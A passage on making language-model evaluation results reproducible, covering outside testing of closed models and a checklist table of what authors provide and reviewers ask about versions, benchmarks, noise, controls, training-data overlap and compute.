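Some results on closed models can still be repeated. An outside evaluator can run its own tests on a dated version and publish the model's answers so that others can rescore them. A developer can give an evaluator early or deeper access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2024 when the British and American AI safety institutes tested o1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compared them with other models. To support a claim about training, a developer could let an auditor inspect the logs of both arms of an experiment. Outsiders can also test a published idea on an open model, though this doesn't check the company's own figures.

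### A checklist for authors and reviewers

| Subject | Authors provide | Reviewers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Whether the result concerns a finished model, a recipe or one component | Do the experiments test that claim? |
| Versions | Commit hashes for weights, tokenizers and datasets, with numerical precision | Do the hashes lead to the right files? |
| Text prediction | BPB, the byte count and the result of an encode-decode check | Did every model score the same bytes? |
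| Benchmarks | Harness configuration, exact prompts and every raw answer | Does one score come out the same from the raw answers? |
| Noise | Paired error bars, and the number of training seeds | Is the gap larger than new seeds would produce? |
| Controls | Every difference between the arms, and all settings tried | Did the baseline get as much tuning? |
| Training text | Corpus version, filters, thresholds and the overlap search | Did the authors tune the filter on these benchmarks? |
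| Compute | Parameters, tokens and FLOPs, with tuning and synthetic text listed separately | How does a public baseline do with the same compute? |
| Selection | The number of candidates, and the winner's score on fresh questions | Did anyone use those questions earlier? |
| Run history | Failed runs, restarts and changes made during training | Do the logs match the description? |
| Withheld items | What is missing, the reason, and a hash of any private file | Can a reviewer get access in confidence? |
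| Instructions | One command for rescoring and one for retesting | Do both work on a clean machine? |
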